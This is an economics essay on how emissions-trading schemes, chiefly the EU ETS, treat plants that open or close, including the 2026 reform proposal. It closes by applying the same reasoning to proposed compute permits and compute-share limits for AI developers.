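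The state can avoid both errors by applying the same benchmark to all plants, old or new, whatever fuel they use. In the last column of the table, the state withdraws €7 per MWh from any plant that closes and gives the same amount to any plant that opens.

| Cost per MWh | Full cost | Fuel-specific allocation for old plants, €7 for new ones | €7 for every plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old coal plant | €48 | €28 | €41 |
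| Existing gas plant | €42 | €32 | €35 |
| New gas plant | €46 | €39 | €39 |
| New wind farm | €41 | €34 | €34 |

Subtracting the same amount from every cost leaves the order unchanged, so wind is again the cheapest and old coal the most expensive. However, the coal plant would receive free allowances for little more than a third of its emissions, which its owner would resist.

The awards also have to be equal per MWh, and a benchmark per MW of capacity does not ensure that. The wind farm in the example has twice the capacity of the gas plant and runs half as many hours, so the same award per MW would give it twice as many allowances for the same electricity. The state would have to assume a realistic number of operating hours for each technology.

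Even then, the benchmark corrects only the choice between plants. The allocation makes every plant appear €7 per MWh cheaper than it is, so at an electricity price of €36 an investor would build the wind farm although it costs €41. A company that helps its customers use less electricity gets no allocation. Åhman and colleagues doubt that states would accept such a strict rule, because states adjust allocations for many reasons. They conclude that any adjustment for entry or closure makes the system less efficient.

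In Dardati's model of American power plants, the two rules have opposite effects on closures. Making plants forfeit their allowances when they close delays closures, while free allowances for new plants attract entrants, which lower the electricity price and cause other plants to close. Each year, 2.5 per cent of plants closed under European-style rules and 2.7 per cent under American ones, so forfeiture had the slightly larger effect.

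Total welfare in the 2013 version of the model was higher under the European rules, because consumers gained more from cheaper electricity than producers lost. Dardati's explanation is that the fixed cost of entering the industry keeps firms out, and free allowances reduce that cost. But building a plant uses real resources, and the welfare formula counts yearly profits without subtracting what entrants spend on building. This favours any rule that attracts more entrants, so the result is weak evidence that the two distortions offset each other.

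### What a transfer rule rescues

A transfer rule links closure to entry by letting the owner of a closing plant keep its allowances if it moves them to a new plant, which then gives up its claim on the reserve. Ellerman points out that the owner therefore gains only the allowances beyond what the new plant would have received from the reserve. If a different company builds the new plant, it will pay for those extra allowances but not for the ones it could get free.

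In Ellerman's closure condition, the loss from closing shrinks from the old plant's whole allocation, ã, to the new plant's award, ẽ:

p = ∂C/∂q + v(r − ẽ/q)

The coal plant with running costs of €30 per MWh received 90 allowances a year for producing 100 MWh. A gas plant with the same output would receive 34.2 under the Danish benchmark. With a transfer, the coal plant's owner keeps the 90 allowances but gives up the 34.2, a net gain of 55.8 allowances, worth €1,116 a year at €20 each. This raises the lowest electricity price at which the coal plant stays open from €32 to €43.16 per MWh. If the owner could close the plant and keep all 90 allowances without building anything, that price would be €50.

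At an electricity price of €40, the owner therefore closes a plant that would have stayed open without the transfer rule. At €45, the plant still runs, although its full cost is €50. The rule also leaves the subsidy for new capacity in place. The new gas plant gets 34.2 free allowances with or without the transfer, so it still needs an average price of only €48.

The rule helps only if someone is building a new plant. In a shrinking industry, an owner who closes a plant may find no new one to take the allowances, and would then lose them all. Where there are few possible buyers, Åhman and colleagues expect the allowances to sell for somewhat less than the market price. They also warn that the authorities might have to check whether a buyer used the allowances at the plant named in the transfer. If all plants had the same benchmark, a transfer would bring no benefit, because the old plant's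 allocation per MWh would equal the new one's.

### Paying for activity ten years earlier

Åhman and colleagues propose a compromise between giving closed plants free allowances forever and cancelling the allowances at once. Under their ten-year rule, a plant's free allocation depends on its activity about ten years earlier. In their example, a state uses average emissions from 2000 to 2002 for every allocation up to 2011. In 2012 it uses the average from 2001 to 2003, and the base period moves forward one year each year after that.

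A plant that closed at the end of 2006 would receive its full allocation through 2015, two-thirds of it in 2016 and one-third in 2017, for a total of ten years' worth of allowances. A new plant would first receive an allocation based on a standard benchmark, preferably calculated from its capacity and a standard number of running hours. After ten years, its allocation would begin to depend on its own past activity.

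American regulators have used shorter lags. A model rule for summer emissions of nitrogen oxides moved the base period forward with a four-year lag. For a later programme, EPA's *Allowance Allocation under the Final Rule TSD* (2023) set out a two-year lag from 2026, under which a generating unit would count as existing if it had burned fuel in the summer two years before. The plan reserved 5 per cent of each state's allowances for newer units, which would normally need the reserve for only their first two full summers.

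A longer lag weakens the incentive to keep a plant open, because an allowance received later is worth less today. Åhman and colleagues give the standard formula:

present value = P ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ⁻ᵇ

Here b is the year of the activity, n is the year in which the owner receives the allowance, P is the allowance's price in year n, and r is the yearly discount rate after inflation. The table applies the formula with a ten-year lag and a constant allowance price of €20. The last column is for the same coal plant, assuming each year of running earns 90 allowances ten years later.

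| Discount rate | Present value of the allowance | Reduction in the incentive | Lowest price at which the coal plant stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | €14.88 | 26 per cent | €36.61 |
| 5 per cent | €12.28 | 39 per cent | €38.95 |
| 7 per cent | €10.17 | 49 per cent | €40.85 |
| 10 per cent | €7.71 | 61 per cent | €43.06 |
| 15 per cent | €4.94 | 75 per cent | €45.55 |

Åhman and colleagues use a discount rate of 10 per cent and conclude that the lag would affect current behaviour "slightly or not at all". At that rate almost 40 per cent of the incentive remains, so their conclusion is too optimistic. At 3 per cent, which might suit a state-owned utility with cheap credit, about three-quarters remains.

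A rising allowance price would weaken the rule further. If the price rose by 5 per cent a year, a €20 allowance would cost €32.58 after ten years, and the lag would reduce the incentive by only 37 per cent at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Where firms can save allowances for later years, economists often expect the price to rise at about the rate of interest, since owners would sell now if they expected a slower rise and keep more if they expected a faster one. In that case, the lag would hardly reduce the incentive.

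Owners would also have to believe that the government will keep paying closed plants for ten years. They would have good reason to doubt it, because Germany's 14-year guarantee lasted only three years. An owner who expects a later government to cancel payments to closed plants may keep a plant running to avoid losing them.

The rule does little to reduce the subsidy for new plants, because they receive their benchmark award from the first year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, ten years of the Danish award would be worth about €210,000 per MW, or 35 per cent of the cost of building the plant. Investors could count on three years of the award, which would cover about half as much.

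### When a higher allowance price restores the balance

The ten-year rule also affects plants that nobody is thinking of closing. If allocation follows past emissions, the coal plant's owner saves €20 today by avoiding a tonne of CO2 but loses 0.9 allowances ten years later. The net gain is €13.06 at a discount rate of 10 per cent and €6.61 at 3 per cent.

Firms with less to gain from cutting emissions buy more allowances, which raises the price until emissions fall to the cap. Suppose firms would meet the cap if avoiding a tonne were worth €20 to them. With allocations like the coal plant's, the allowance price would have to reach about €31 at a discount rate of 10 per cent and €61 at 3 per cent. In simulations, Rosendahl's *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating* also found that the allowance price was likely to be several times the cost of avoiding another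 tonne, unless the government auctioned a large share of allowances or gave them away in fixed amounts.

The higher price can also correct decisions to open and close plants. At €30.63 per allowance, the coal plant pays €30.63 for each MWh's emissions and earns future allowances with a present value of €10.63, a net cost of €20. With running costs of €30, its owner needs €50 per MWh to keep it open, the same as with a fixed gift. According to *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering* (2008), this is a general result in theory, and firms have the same incentives to enter and leave as under a permanent allocation provided governments keep moving the base year for emissions forward.

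The two distortions cancel out here, but only if the allowance price is free to rise and all plants earn future allowances at the same rate per tonne. A price cap would interfere, as would the immediate benchmark award for new plants under the ten-year rule. Rosendahl also finds that the system may be unable to reach the cheapest outcome if the cost of cutting emissions rises too fast.

### Simpler rules and what they cost

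The simplest alternative is to leave allocations unchanged when plants open or close, so that closed plants keep their allowances and new plants buy theirs, as in the American sulphur dioxide programme. Åhman and colleagues wanted the EU to require states to let closed plants keep their allocations, which would remove the best reason for giving allowances to new plants. They did not recommend banning all adjustments, partly because new entrants may pay more for capital and partly because states and industry strongly wanted the adjustments.

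The rule works only if owners hold their allowances as property. Pezzey, in *Emission Taxes and Tradeable Permits*, traces a disagreement among economists about long-run efficiency to whether they treat free allowances as property that a firm keeps whatever it does or as a subsidy for firms that produce. Treating them as property is efficient, but the government then has to defend giving free allowances to the owners of demolished plants while new competitors buy allowances for every tonne they emit.

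If the government auctions every allowance, it has no free allowances to withdraw from a closing plant or give to a new one. Kling and Zhao (2000), in *On the Long-Run Efficiency of Auctioned vs. Free Permits*, conclude that where allowances affect entry and exit, the government should auction all of them for a global pollutant. CO2 is a global pollutant because a tonne does the same damage wherever a plant emits it. For local pollutants, they find that some free allowances are efficient.

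Auctions are also easier to defend as fair, since old and new plants pay the same price and the public receives the revenue. The government can use that revenue to cut taxes on work or investment. But incumbents lose a great deal compared with free allocation. Åhman and colleagues put the value of the EU's allowances in 2005 at about €38 billion a year and describe free allocation as critical to winning political support for the American programme.

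A government that auctions allowances still has to decide whether to lower the cap when a plant closes. After the Neurath A and Frechen power stations closed in 2022, Germany cancelled 514,000 allowances so that plants elsewhere could not use them, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany cancels first emissions allowances freed up by coal exit*. The cancellation reduces total emissions without giving owners a reason to keep plants open.

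A third option is to give incumbents a fixed number of free allowances until an announced date and auction all allowances after that. The free allowances must continue until that date even if the plant closes, or the closure incentive returns. Ten years of free allowances are worth 61 per cent of the value of a permanent stream at a discount rate of 10 per cent, but only 26 per cent at 3 per cent. Firms with higher discount rates therefore lose less from an end date.

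An end date also makes sense because the case for compensation weakens as a plant loses value. A plant that loses 10 per cent of its value each year has about a third left after ten years. Åhman and colleagues suggest a second ten-year rule, under which auctions would gradually replace free allocation after the first decade. American proposals of the time would have moved to auctioning much more slowly. The Bush administration's original "Clear Skies" plan would have taken 50 years to reach full auctioning. A national energy commission proposed auctioning 5 per cent of greenhouse gas allowances for three years and raising the share to 10 per cent over the next ten years.

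Pezzey (2006) proposes a compromise that needs no end date. The government would give firms free allowances up to a threshold and auction the rest. This makes a carbon price easier to accept than full auctioning does, and it still raises revenue. If firms keep their free allowances when they close, the scheme also does not distort their decisions, but the payments to closed plants never stop.

An end date avoids permanent payments, but incumbents have a strong incentive to lobby for an extension as the date approaches. If they expect the government to base the extension on recent activity, they will keep old plants running to qualify for it.

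## Competition between states and the common EU rules since 2013

Until 2012, each member state wrote its own entry and closure rules, although power stations and factories in different states competed in the same markets. Åhman and colleagues argued in 2005 that the EU should set these rules centrally. A state had little reason to correct its own rules alone, because if it stopped subsidising new plants, it would have lost investment to its neighbours, while most of the benefits of a more efficient market would have gone to other states.

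### Why states were generous to new plants and strict about closure

A new power station brings jobs and tax revenue to the state where it is built, but the cost of overcapacity falls on the whole market. Ellerman expects overcapacity to lower the product's price, which in an interconnected electricity market also reduces the income of generators in neighbouring states.

Reserving free allowances for new plants cost a government little. It had to give away at least 95 per cent of its allowances in the first period, so most of the reserved allowances would otherwise have gone free to existing plants.

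Closure rules followed the same logic. An owner who could close a plant and keep its allowances could sell them and invest the money in another country. The state would lose the jobs, while firms across Europe would share the savings from shifting production away from an inefficient plant. Withdrawing the allowances gave the owner a reason to stay. Germany's transfer rule had a similar effect because the replacement plant had to be in Germany.

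Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by choosing one option whatever the others do, but if all of them choose it, they end up worse off than if they had all chosen the other. Suppose two equal states are deciding whether to give new plants free allowances. A state that does so gains €40 million a year in wages and taxes, €30 million of it from investment that the other state loses. The unneeded capacity also costs the market €30 million a year, after subtracting what consumers gain from lower prices, and each state bears half of that. The table shows the yearly result in millions of euros.

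| | State B gives nothing | State B gives free allowances |
|---|---|---|
| State A gives nothing | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −45, B: +25 |
| State A gives free allowances | A: +25, B: −45 | A: −20, B: −20 |

State A is €25 million better off if it gives free allowances, whatever state B does. State B faces the same choice, so both give free allowances and both lose €20 million. With 25 states, the temptation to give free allowances is greater because each state bears only a small share of the cost of its own overbuilding.

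American experience fits this explanation. Neuhoff and colleagues describe free allocation to new plants as unique to the EU system, apart from a few reserves in the American nitrogen oxides programme, where states rather than Congress decided on allocation.

Competition does not explain every national rule. Sweden, for example, was strict with new power plants and lenient about closure. Most Swedish electricity came from hydropower and nuclear plants, so Sweden may have had less to gain from subsidising new fossil-fuel plants.

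### The Nordic studies

The Nordic countries shared an integrated electricity market but had different national allocation rules, which made them a good place to study this competition. Researchers at IVL, the Swedish Environmental Research Institute, completed two studies of it in 2006.

IVL's *Harmonising New Entrant allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors*, a report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, compared how many free allowances standard energy plants would receive in different northern European countries. It concluded that the allocation rules affected investment decisions and could significantly distort competition.

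Åhman and Holmgren (2006), in *New entrant allocation in the Nordic energy sectors*, calculated the allocation that two hypothetical energy plants would receive in several member states under the rules for both trading periods. They also interviewed policymakers and industry representatives. They found that a year's free allowances were worth about as much as the fixed investment cost of a new plant, and were significant compared with its expected revenue from electricity.

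At €20 each, the allowances for the Danish gas plant in Ellerman's example covered only 38 per cent of the investment cost, which is presumably a yearly charge. The share would be larger with a higher allowance price or in a state that gave the plant more allowances.

Both studies recommended that the Nordic countries give new energy plants no free allowances, so operators would have to buy them from the government or on the market. The countries would also have to change their rules for existing plants so that new ones were not at a disadvantage, and Åhman and Holmgren included the closure rules among those to change. Their second choice was a common set of Nordic benchmarks. The first study also suggested that governments fix allocations for longer periods to give investors more certainty.

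A Nordic agreement would have ended the competition among the Nordic countries, but not their competition with Germany. *Impact of CO2 quota allocation to new entrants in the electricity market* (Miljøstyrelsen, 2007), a study for the Danish environment agency, modelled investment in the German and Nordic power markets up to 2022. In the model, free allowances for new plants raised investment in Germany by almost 10,000 MW but total investment by only 6,000 MW, so they reduced investment in the Nordic countries by roughly 4,000 MW.

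Investors in the model also chose more coal and less gas and wind. By 2022, this added about 40 million tonnes a year to emissions in the region, compared with the roughly 100 million tonnes that emissions trading saved at an allowance price of €20. Under a binding cap, other firms would have had to cut their emissions by the same amount. The model probably overstates what happened, because it allowed new plants only from 2010 and the EU ended free allocation for most electricity in 2013. Real investors could therefore expect far fewer years of free allowances than those in the model.

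The Commission never thought that new plants needed free allowances, but it left the choice to the states. In 2006 it wrote, as quoted by Miljøstyrelsen, that making new plants buy allowances was "in accordance with the principle of equal treatment".

### A single reserve from 2013

The EU took most of these decisions away from the states in 2013. *Architecture of the EU Emissions Trading System in Phase 3* (Löfgren, Burtraw and colleagues, 2015) describes how a central cap replaced the sum of the national plans and common benchmarks for each product replaced national formulas for industry. Firms had received about 97 per cent of allowances free between 2005 and 2012. From 2013 to 2020, governments were to auction roughly half.

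Most electricity generation no longer qualified for free allowances. Some states could still give them to power plants, but the value was supposed to go into modernising the electricity sector. For most of the power industry, the EU moved its members to the top left cell of the table, where nobody subsidises new plants. Power was also the industry that least needed protection from foreign competitors.

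For industry, the EU replaced the national reserves with a single reserve containing 5 per cent of all allowances for 2013–2020. The cap started at 2,084 million allowances and fell by about 38 million a year, so the eight-year total was 15.6 billion and the reserve about 780 million. The EU used 300 million allowances from the reserve to fund renewable energy and carbon capture projects, leaving about 480 million for new plants and extensions.

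That turned out to be generous. Löfgren and colleagues report that by 2015, market analysts expected 500 to 900 million allowances to be left over at the end of the period, and the Commission expected 550 to 700 million. These forecasts include allowances intended for existing factories as well as the reserve, so they do not show how many allowances new plants claimed, but they suggest that the reserve was in no danger of running out.

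The common rules kept the penalty for closing. Under Article 10a(19) of the directive, an installation that has ceased operating receives no more free allowances. It counts as having ceased if its emissions permit has expired or been withdrawn, or if it is technically impossible to operate or restart the plant. The thresholds for partial closure, which led cement companies to produce unneeded clinker, also applied.

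A factory could now expect the same allocation in any member state, so states could no longer use their reserves to outbid each other. But in industry, they all still subsidised new capacity and bore the cost of overbuilding, as in the bottom right cell of the table. States also kept some freedom to compensate electricity-intensive firms for higher power prices, though Löfgren and colleagues found no evidence that governments had used this aid strategically to support domestic industry.

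### Allocation that follows output

Since 2021, a plant's free allocation has followed its output. Each year, the authorities compare the plant's average output over the previous two years with the output used to set its allocation for the period. If the two differ by more than 15 per cent, the authorities adjust the allocation up or down. The extra allowances for growing plants come from the new entrant reserve, which also receives the allowances that shrinking plants lose.

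The EU stocked this reserve with free allowances left over from the period to 2020 and 200 million allowances from the market stability reserve. The market stability reserve holds allowances that the EU keeps out of auctions when the market has a large surplus.

Suppose a plant has a historical output of 100,000 tonnes a year and a benchmark of 0.7 allowances per tonne, so it starts with 70,000 allowances a year. The table shows what happens as its output declines and then stops, if the owner keeps the emissions permit.

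| Output in the year (tonnes) | Two-year average (tonnes) | Change from historical level | Allowances for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 95,000 | −5% | 70,000 |
| 84,000 | 87,000 | −13% | 70,000 |
| 78,000 | 81,000 | −19% | 56,700 |
| 0 | 39,000 | −61% | 27,300 |
| 0 | 0 | −100% | 0 |

The owner of an idle plant can still collect some allowances for a year, but gains nothing by keeping it idle longer. Because the authorities apply the test separately to each product, the owner of the Teesside steelworks could not have kept the allowances for steel by running the coke ovens.

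Owners still have a reason to stay just above a threshold, but it is weaker. This plant would lose about 10,500 allowances by falling just below 85 per cent of its historical output. Under the 2013 rules, it would have lost 35,000 by falling just below the 50 per cent threshold.

These are ex post adjustments, which the Commission refused to let Germany make in 2004. They have the effect the Commission warned about then, because they reward output. An extra tonne of product raises two successive averages by half a tonne each, so once the plant is outside the 15 per cent band, it receives roughly 0.7 allowances for that tonne over two years. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) puts the value of 400 million allowances at about €30 billion, or €75 each. If the plant emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product, the owner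 uses allowances worth €60 for the extra tonne and receives new ones worth €52.50, leaving a net carbon cost of €7.50.

This solved part of the entry and closure problem. The subsidy for staying open no longer grows as a plant declines, but stays near 0.7 allowances per tonne. A new plant making the same product receives the same benchmark, so the rules no longer favour either the old plant or a cleaner new one. This is close to the uniform treatment of entry and closure that Åhman and colleagues considered too strict for states to accept.

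But under the new rules, the subsidy for production itself lasts as long as free allocation does. An owner who closes the plant still loses €52.50 in allowances for every tonne it would have made, and anyone who builds a new plant can expect to receive the same amount per tonne. Europe may therefore keep too many factories open in total, even if the right ones close first.

The argument for accepting this drawback is that an allocation tied to output, unlike a fixed gift of allowances, discourages firms from moving production abroad. It still rewards cleaner methods. An owner who cuts the plant's emissions by 0.1 tonnes per tonne of product saves the full €7.50 on each tonne made, because the benchmark does not depend on the plant's own emissions.

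The main objection is that the prices customers pay barely reflect the carbon price. If cement stays cheap, builders have little reason to use less of it or switch to another material, a problem that Neuhoff and colleagues raised in 2006. The rest of the economy must then make larger and more expensive emissions cuts to stay under the cap.

The European Commission concedes in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that in many sectors, such as steel, cement and chemicals, free allocation "has not been conducive to driving transformational change". Its evaluation found that power companies had probably cut emissions more than industry had, partly because they received no free allowances. Other climate policies also helped the power sector.

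On balance, allocating allowances by output is a sensible way to protect goods that compete with imports on which nobody has paid a carbon price. It is much harder to justify once importers pay for their emissions too, although European exporters would still compete abroad with producers who pay no carbon price.

### The reform proposed in July 2026

On 17 July 2026, the Commission proposed to extend free allocation beyond 2030 and attach new conditions to it. Since 2013, the EU has given away allowances worth €255 billion, almost as much as the €270 billion it has raised from auctions.

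#### New, closed and replaced plants

Under the proposed Article 3(h), a new entrant is an installation that obtains an emissions permit "for the first time" within a set window. The window opens three months before states must submit their list of installations for a five-year period and closes on the last day of that period. For 2031–2035, the list is due on 30 September 2029, so the window would run from the end of June 2029 to the end of 2035. Under the present definitions, a plant that gets its permit in the last 18 months of a period is neither a new entrant nor an incumbent. The change would close this gap from 2028. The proposed definition omits extensions, which the 2003 directive treated as new entrants, but the 15 per cent rule already covers growth.

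The Commission would add 50 million allowances to the new entrant reserve and stop returning unused ones to the market stability reserve. It would also stop reducing new entrants' allocations each year in line with the cap, to avoid discouraging investment in clean plants. However, it could also use the new entrant reserve as an investment fund, as in 2013, by drawing on it to help finance a new subsidy for early industrial projects if other sources provide less than the 400 million allowances planned.

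The proposal does not change the definition of cessation in Article 10a(19). That definition depends largely on permits, and national practice in granting, suspending and withdrawing them still differs. The more important change may therefore be a new power for the Commission to set common rules for these decisions.

Under a new Article 6(4), a plant that receives its first permit, loses it and obtains another within the same window could return to the trading system only in the next five-year period. The rule would prevent owners from restarting a plant to claim a new allocation. Read literally, though, it would also exempt the plant from surrendering allowances until then, even though the plant is running again.

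Plants that change their production process would be treated better than under Germany's 2004 plan, which risked penalising a switch to biomass. Some plants are in the system only because their combustion units exceed 20 MW. If the owner of such a plant cuts emissions by changing the process, and this takes the units below that limit, the plant could stay in the system for the rest of the current five-year period and the two after it. For example, a plant converted in 2031 could stay until the end of 2045.

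The proposal has no transfer rule for replaced plants. An owner who closes one factory and builds another elsewhere in the EU loses the allocation for the first and applies to the reserve for the second. With a common benchmark, a transfer rule would add little.

#### Investment and relocation

From 2031, most owners would have to submit a plan to invest in cutting emissions within the EU. The investment would have to be worth at least as much as the plant's free allocation for the five-year period and lead to "significant" emission reductions, a term the Commission would define later. Owners would receive 80 per cent of the allocation in yearly instalments once the authorities had approved the plan, and the other 20 per cent once the authorities had confirmed the investment and the emission reductions.

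The plant in the example would receive 350,000 allowances over five years, worth €26.25 million at €75 each, and its owner would have to invest the same amount. But an owner who submitted a plan and never carried it out would lose only the last fifth of the allowances, worth €5.25 million. The proposed Article 10a does not require the owner to repay the other €21 million for failing to invest. The owner therefore has a financial reason to invest only if the project would earn back at least €21 million in other ways, so the condition is much weaker than it first appears.

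Several groups would be exempt, including the most efficient 10 per cent of plants in each sector and plants that already have zero or low emissions. Owners could also form a pool, even across borders, and concentrate their investment in a few plants.

The proposal would also penalise relocation directly. An owner who moved production outside the EU would have to return the yearly instalments of allowances it had received for "the relevant allocation period". If the example plant's owner left at the end of 2034, after four years of instalments, it would have to return 224,000 allowances, worth €16.8 million. Moving production to another member state would not trigger repayment.

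This rule targets production moving abroad more precisely than an ordinary closure rule, but it will be difficult to enforce. If a company closes a European plant because demand has fallen and later expands one in Asia, the authorities would have to decide whether it had transferred production. If repayment covers only the period in which the owner leaves, an owner who waits until January 2036 would have little to repay. Closures could then bunch around the end of each period, as they did in 2007 and 2012. The last fifth of the allocation might delay some closures, because the authorities have up to two years after the period ends to confirm the investment.

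For industries such as cement, the planned end of free allocation matters more than any of these conditions. The Commission wants to phase out their free allocation more slowly than current law does, as the EU phases in its charge on the carbon in imports. These industries would keep 59 per cent of their free allocation in 2030, 15 per cent from 2034 to 2037 and nothing from 2038. If the example plant belonged to one of them, the subsidy for staying open would fall from €52.50 per tonne to about €8 in 2034 and to zero in 2038. Other industries at risk of losing production to foreign competitors would keep their free allowances until 2040.

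#### Reactions and negotiations

The member states' leaders had asked for a review in March 2026. They wanted a less volatile carbon price with less effect on electricity bills, while preserving the price signal for investment. The Commission's public consultation drew 540 responses. Respondents broadly supported continuing free allocation, particularly those in industry, while support for the investment conditions came mainly from the energy sector and civil society.

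The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, approved the draft assessment in April with reservations. One reservation was that the Commission had not sufficiently quantified how free allowances affect emissions and investment. The Commission added evidence in response, but the criticism concerns the main premise of the investment conditions.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the directive before it becomes law. They and the Commission aim to reach agreement in the first quarter of 2027.

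## AI developers that enter late or stop under a compute cap

A government capping compute would first have to decide which activity requires a compute permit, a right to use or hold a stated amount of compute. That choice determines when a developer counts as having entered or left the system.

### What a compute permit could cover

The proposals published so far suggest three kinds of permit.

| The permit covers | A developer enters when | A developer closes when |
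|---|---|---|
| Training runs | it starts its first run above a size threshold | it starts no such run for a stated period |
| Chips held | it first holds more AI chips than the rules exempt | it sells, scraps or permanently disconnects them |
| Running models | its compute for serving users first exceeds a threshold | it withdraws its models from users |

Training happens in bursts. A developer that trains one very large model every 18 months might do no training that needs a permit in a given calendar year, and a yearly closure test would then count it as closed. The regulator would have to look at training over several years instead.

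Chips raise the same problem as mothballed power plants, because an owner can keep them without using them. Many developers also rent chips from cloud companies. If the owner of the chips holds the permit, a developer can start or stop and the permit holder stays the same.

Running models for customers is the easiest activity to observe, since companies do it every day and charge for it, but capping it does not limit how capable the next model will be.

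A permit for chips would not have to cover ordinary computers such as laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100, a specialised AI chip, at $40,000, and argues that hundreds of smaller chips would be a poor substitute.

### Newcomers that have to buy permits

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, partly by their size, and cap the total compute available for them in each period. Permit auctions would raise revenue. The number of permits a developer needs would depend on how much compute it uses and on independent evaluations of its safeguards. For example, a run that uses 100 units of compute might need 80 permits if the safeguards are strong and 120 if they are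 weak.

A newcomer would pay the same price per permit as an established developer, but it might need more permits because, unlike the incumbent, it has no earlier large model for evaluators to test. If the regulator treats unproven developers as risky, it might require 120 permits from a newcomer for a run that requires 80 from a well-rated incumbent. At $1 million per permit, the newcomer would pay $120 million and the incumbent $80 million. This may be justified if newcomers are riskier. If the regulator does not know whether they are, it would be fairer to require 100 permits from every developer until there is evidence to raise or lower the number.

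*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI forecasters at AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends selling permits for the chips themselves. In its "Plan A", the United States, China and other countries delay building AI far more capable than humans until 2040. Countries would cap the production of compute and robots, sell permits to build them to the highest bidder, let companies trade the permits, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*).

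A cap on chip production leaves existing chips with their owners. Suppose a new chip costs $30,000 to make and the permit for it costs $10,000. A newcomer pays $40,000 per chip, while an incumbent that bought the same chip before the cap paid only $30,000. But the incumbent could sell its chip for about $40,000, so it gives up about as much by keeping the chip as the newcomer pays to buy one. Like free allowances, the cap makes the incumbent richer without lowering the opportunity cost of using its chips.

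According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, chip makers would supply only licensed customers, and the chips would go to data centres that both countries can inspect. Existing companies would continue to train the models. Strict licensing could therefore keep out even a newcomer that can afford the permits. But Plan A would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. That would save newcomers much of the cost of research, although they would still have to pay for compute.

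The objection that newcomers pay more for capital is stronger for compute permits than it was for emission allowances, which power companies could buy after selling their electricity. A developer must train a model before earning anything from it, and a regulator could not safely let it buy the permits after training, because a fine for not having enough would not undo a dangerous training run. If a newcomer buys $120 million of permits 18 months before its first sale and pays 10 per cent interest, financing them costs about $18 million. An incumbent that borrows at 5 per cent pays about $9 million to finance the same purchase.

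### Free permits that follow use

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would give permits away, because they fear that developers would otherwise move abroad. Their aim is to save energy and help smaller companies compete. The permits cover only running models, since Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on training would harm research. Companies that use less than a set amount of compute are exempt. Every other company receives

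permits = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the company's compute use in FLOP, and the benchmark is the power that a FLOP should need. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can, for example, raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that behaves like a monopolist. A company that needs less power per FLOP than the benchmark has permits left over to sell.

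If output means past use, a company without a record gets no permits, whatever its benchmark or assistance factor. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's two-year average as a possible measure. Under that rule, a company that starts at 100 units a year would receive permits for 0 units in its first year, 50 in its second and 100 from its third. A company that grows slowly has an easier start, because it is exempt while it builds a record.

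Bornstein and Bedi expect start-ups and academics to earn money by selling spare permits. But companies and universities below the threshold would receive no permits to sell, and a start-up that began above it would have to buy permits first. Most of the income would go to efficient companies that are already large.

The formula also undermines their proof that the system reduces compute use. In their model, a developer that uses x units of compute is left with an error of 1/xᵏ, where k measures how quickly more compute reduces the error. Each unit costs a. Without permits, the developer does best at

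x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If each unit also requires a permit with a market price of b, and the developer has a fixed free allocation, it does best at

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is always less. The size of the free allocation drops out for the same reason that a fixed gift of allowances dropped out of Ellerman's profit equation.

Under their own formula, however, the allocation is not fixed, because a company that uses more compute receives more permits. Bornstein and Bedi do not calculate the effect of this, but it takes only one more step in their model. Suppose the developer gets back a share s of a permit for every unit it uses. It then pays for only 1 − s permits per unit and maximises

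−1/xᵏ − ax − b(1 − s)x

The best choice becomes

x = (k/(a + b(1 − s)))^(1/(k+1))

If s is 1, the permit price disappears from the formula and the developer uses as much compute as it would without a permit system. The table shows the result for k = 1 and a = b = 0.01.

| Permits returned per unit used (s) | Compute used | Change from no permit system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed allocation) | 7.07 | −29% |
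| 0.5 | 8.16 | −18% |
| 0.9 | 9.53 | −5% |
| 1 | 10.00 | none |
| 1.2 | 11.18 | +12% |

In Bornstein and Bedi's system, s equals the benchmark times the assistance factor, divided by the power the company needs per FLOP. With an assistance factor of 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark has an s of 1 and no reason to use less compute. A company that needs a sixth less power per FLOP than the benchmark has an s of 1.2, so the system pays it to use more compute.

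A delay helps only a little. If permits follow a two-year average, the developer receives half of the return one year later and half two years later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an s of 1 is then worth 0.87, and compute use falls by 6 per cent.

The formula still rewards companies for needing less power per FLOP, which is one of Bornstein and Bedi's aims. A regulator could also enforce a cap on total use by fixing the number of permits and scaling down everyone's allocation. The permit price would then rise until use fell to the cap. With an s of 0.9, the price would have to be ten times as high as under a fixed allocation to reduce use by the same amount.

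### A limit on the share of compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to limit the share of a company's compute that goes into capabilities research, meaning work that makes its models more capable. This would not require permits. Companies would log what their chips do and regularly publish a breakdown for outside auditors to check. In their example, a company without a limit uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year.

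Developers can enter such a system without an allocation, and they have none to lose if they stop. But the limit could disadvantage newcomers. To use 100 units of compute for capabilities research, a company would need 667 units in total. An established developer can earn money from the other 567 by serving customers. A newcomer that has not finished its first model has no customers of its own, so it would have to run other companies' models, rent out the capacity or leave the chips idle.

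AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests even stricter shares. Companies might have to use 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 per cent, so a newcomer would need 2,000 units of compute to use 100 for capabilities.

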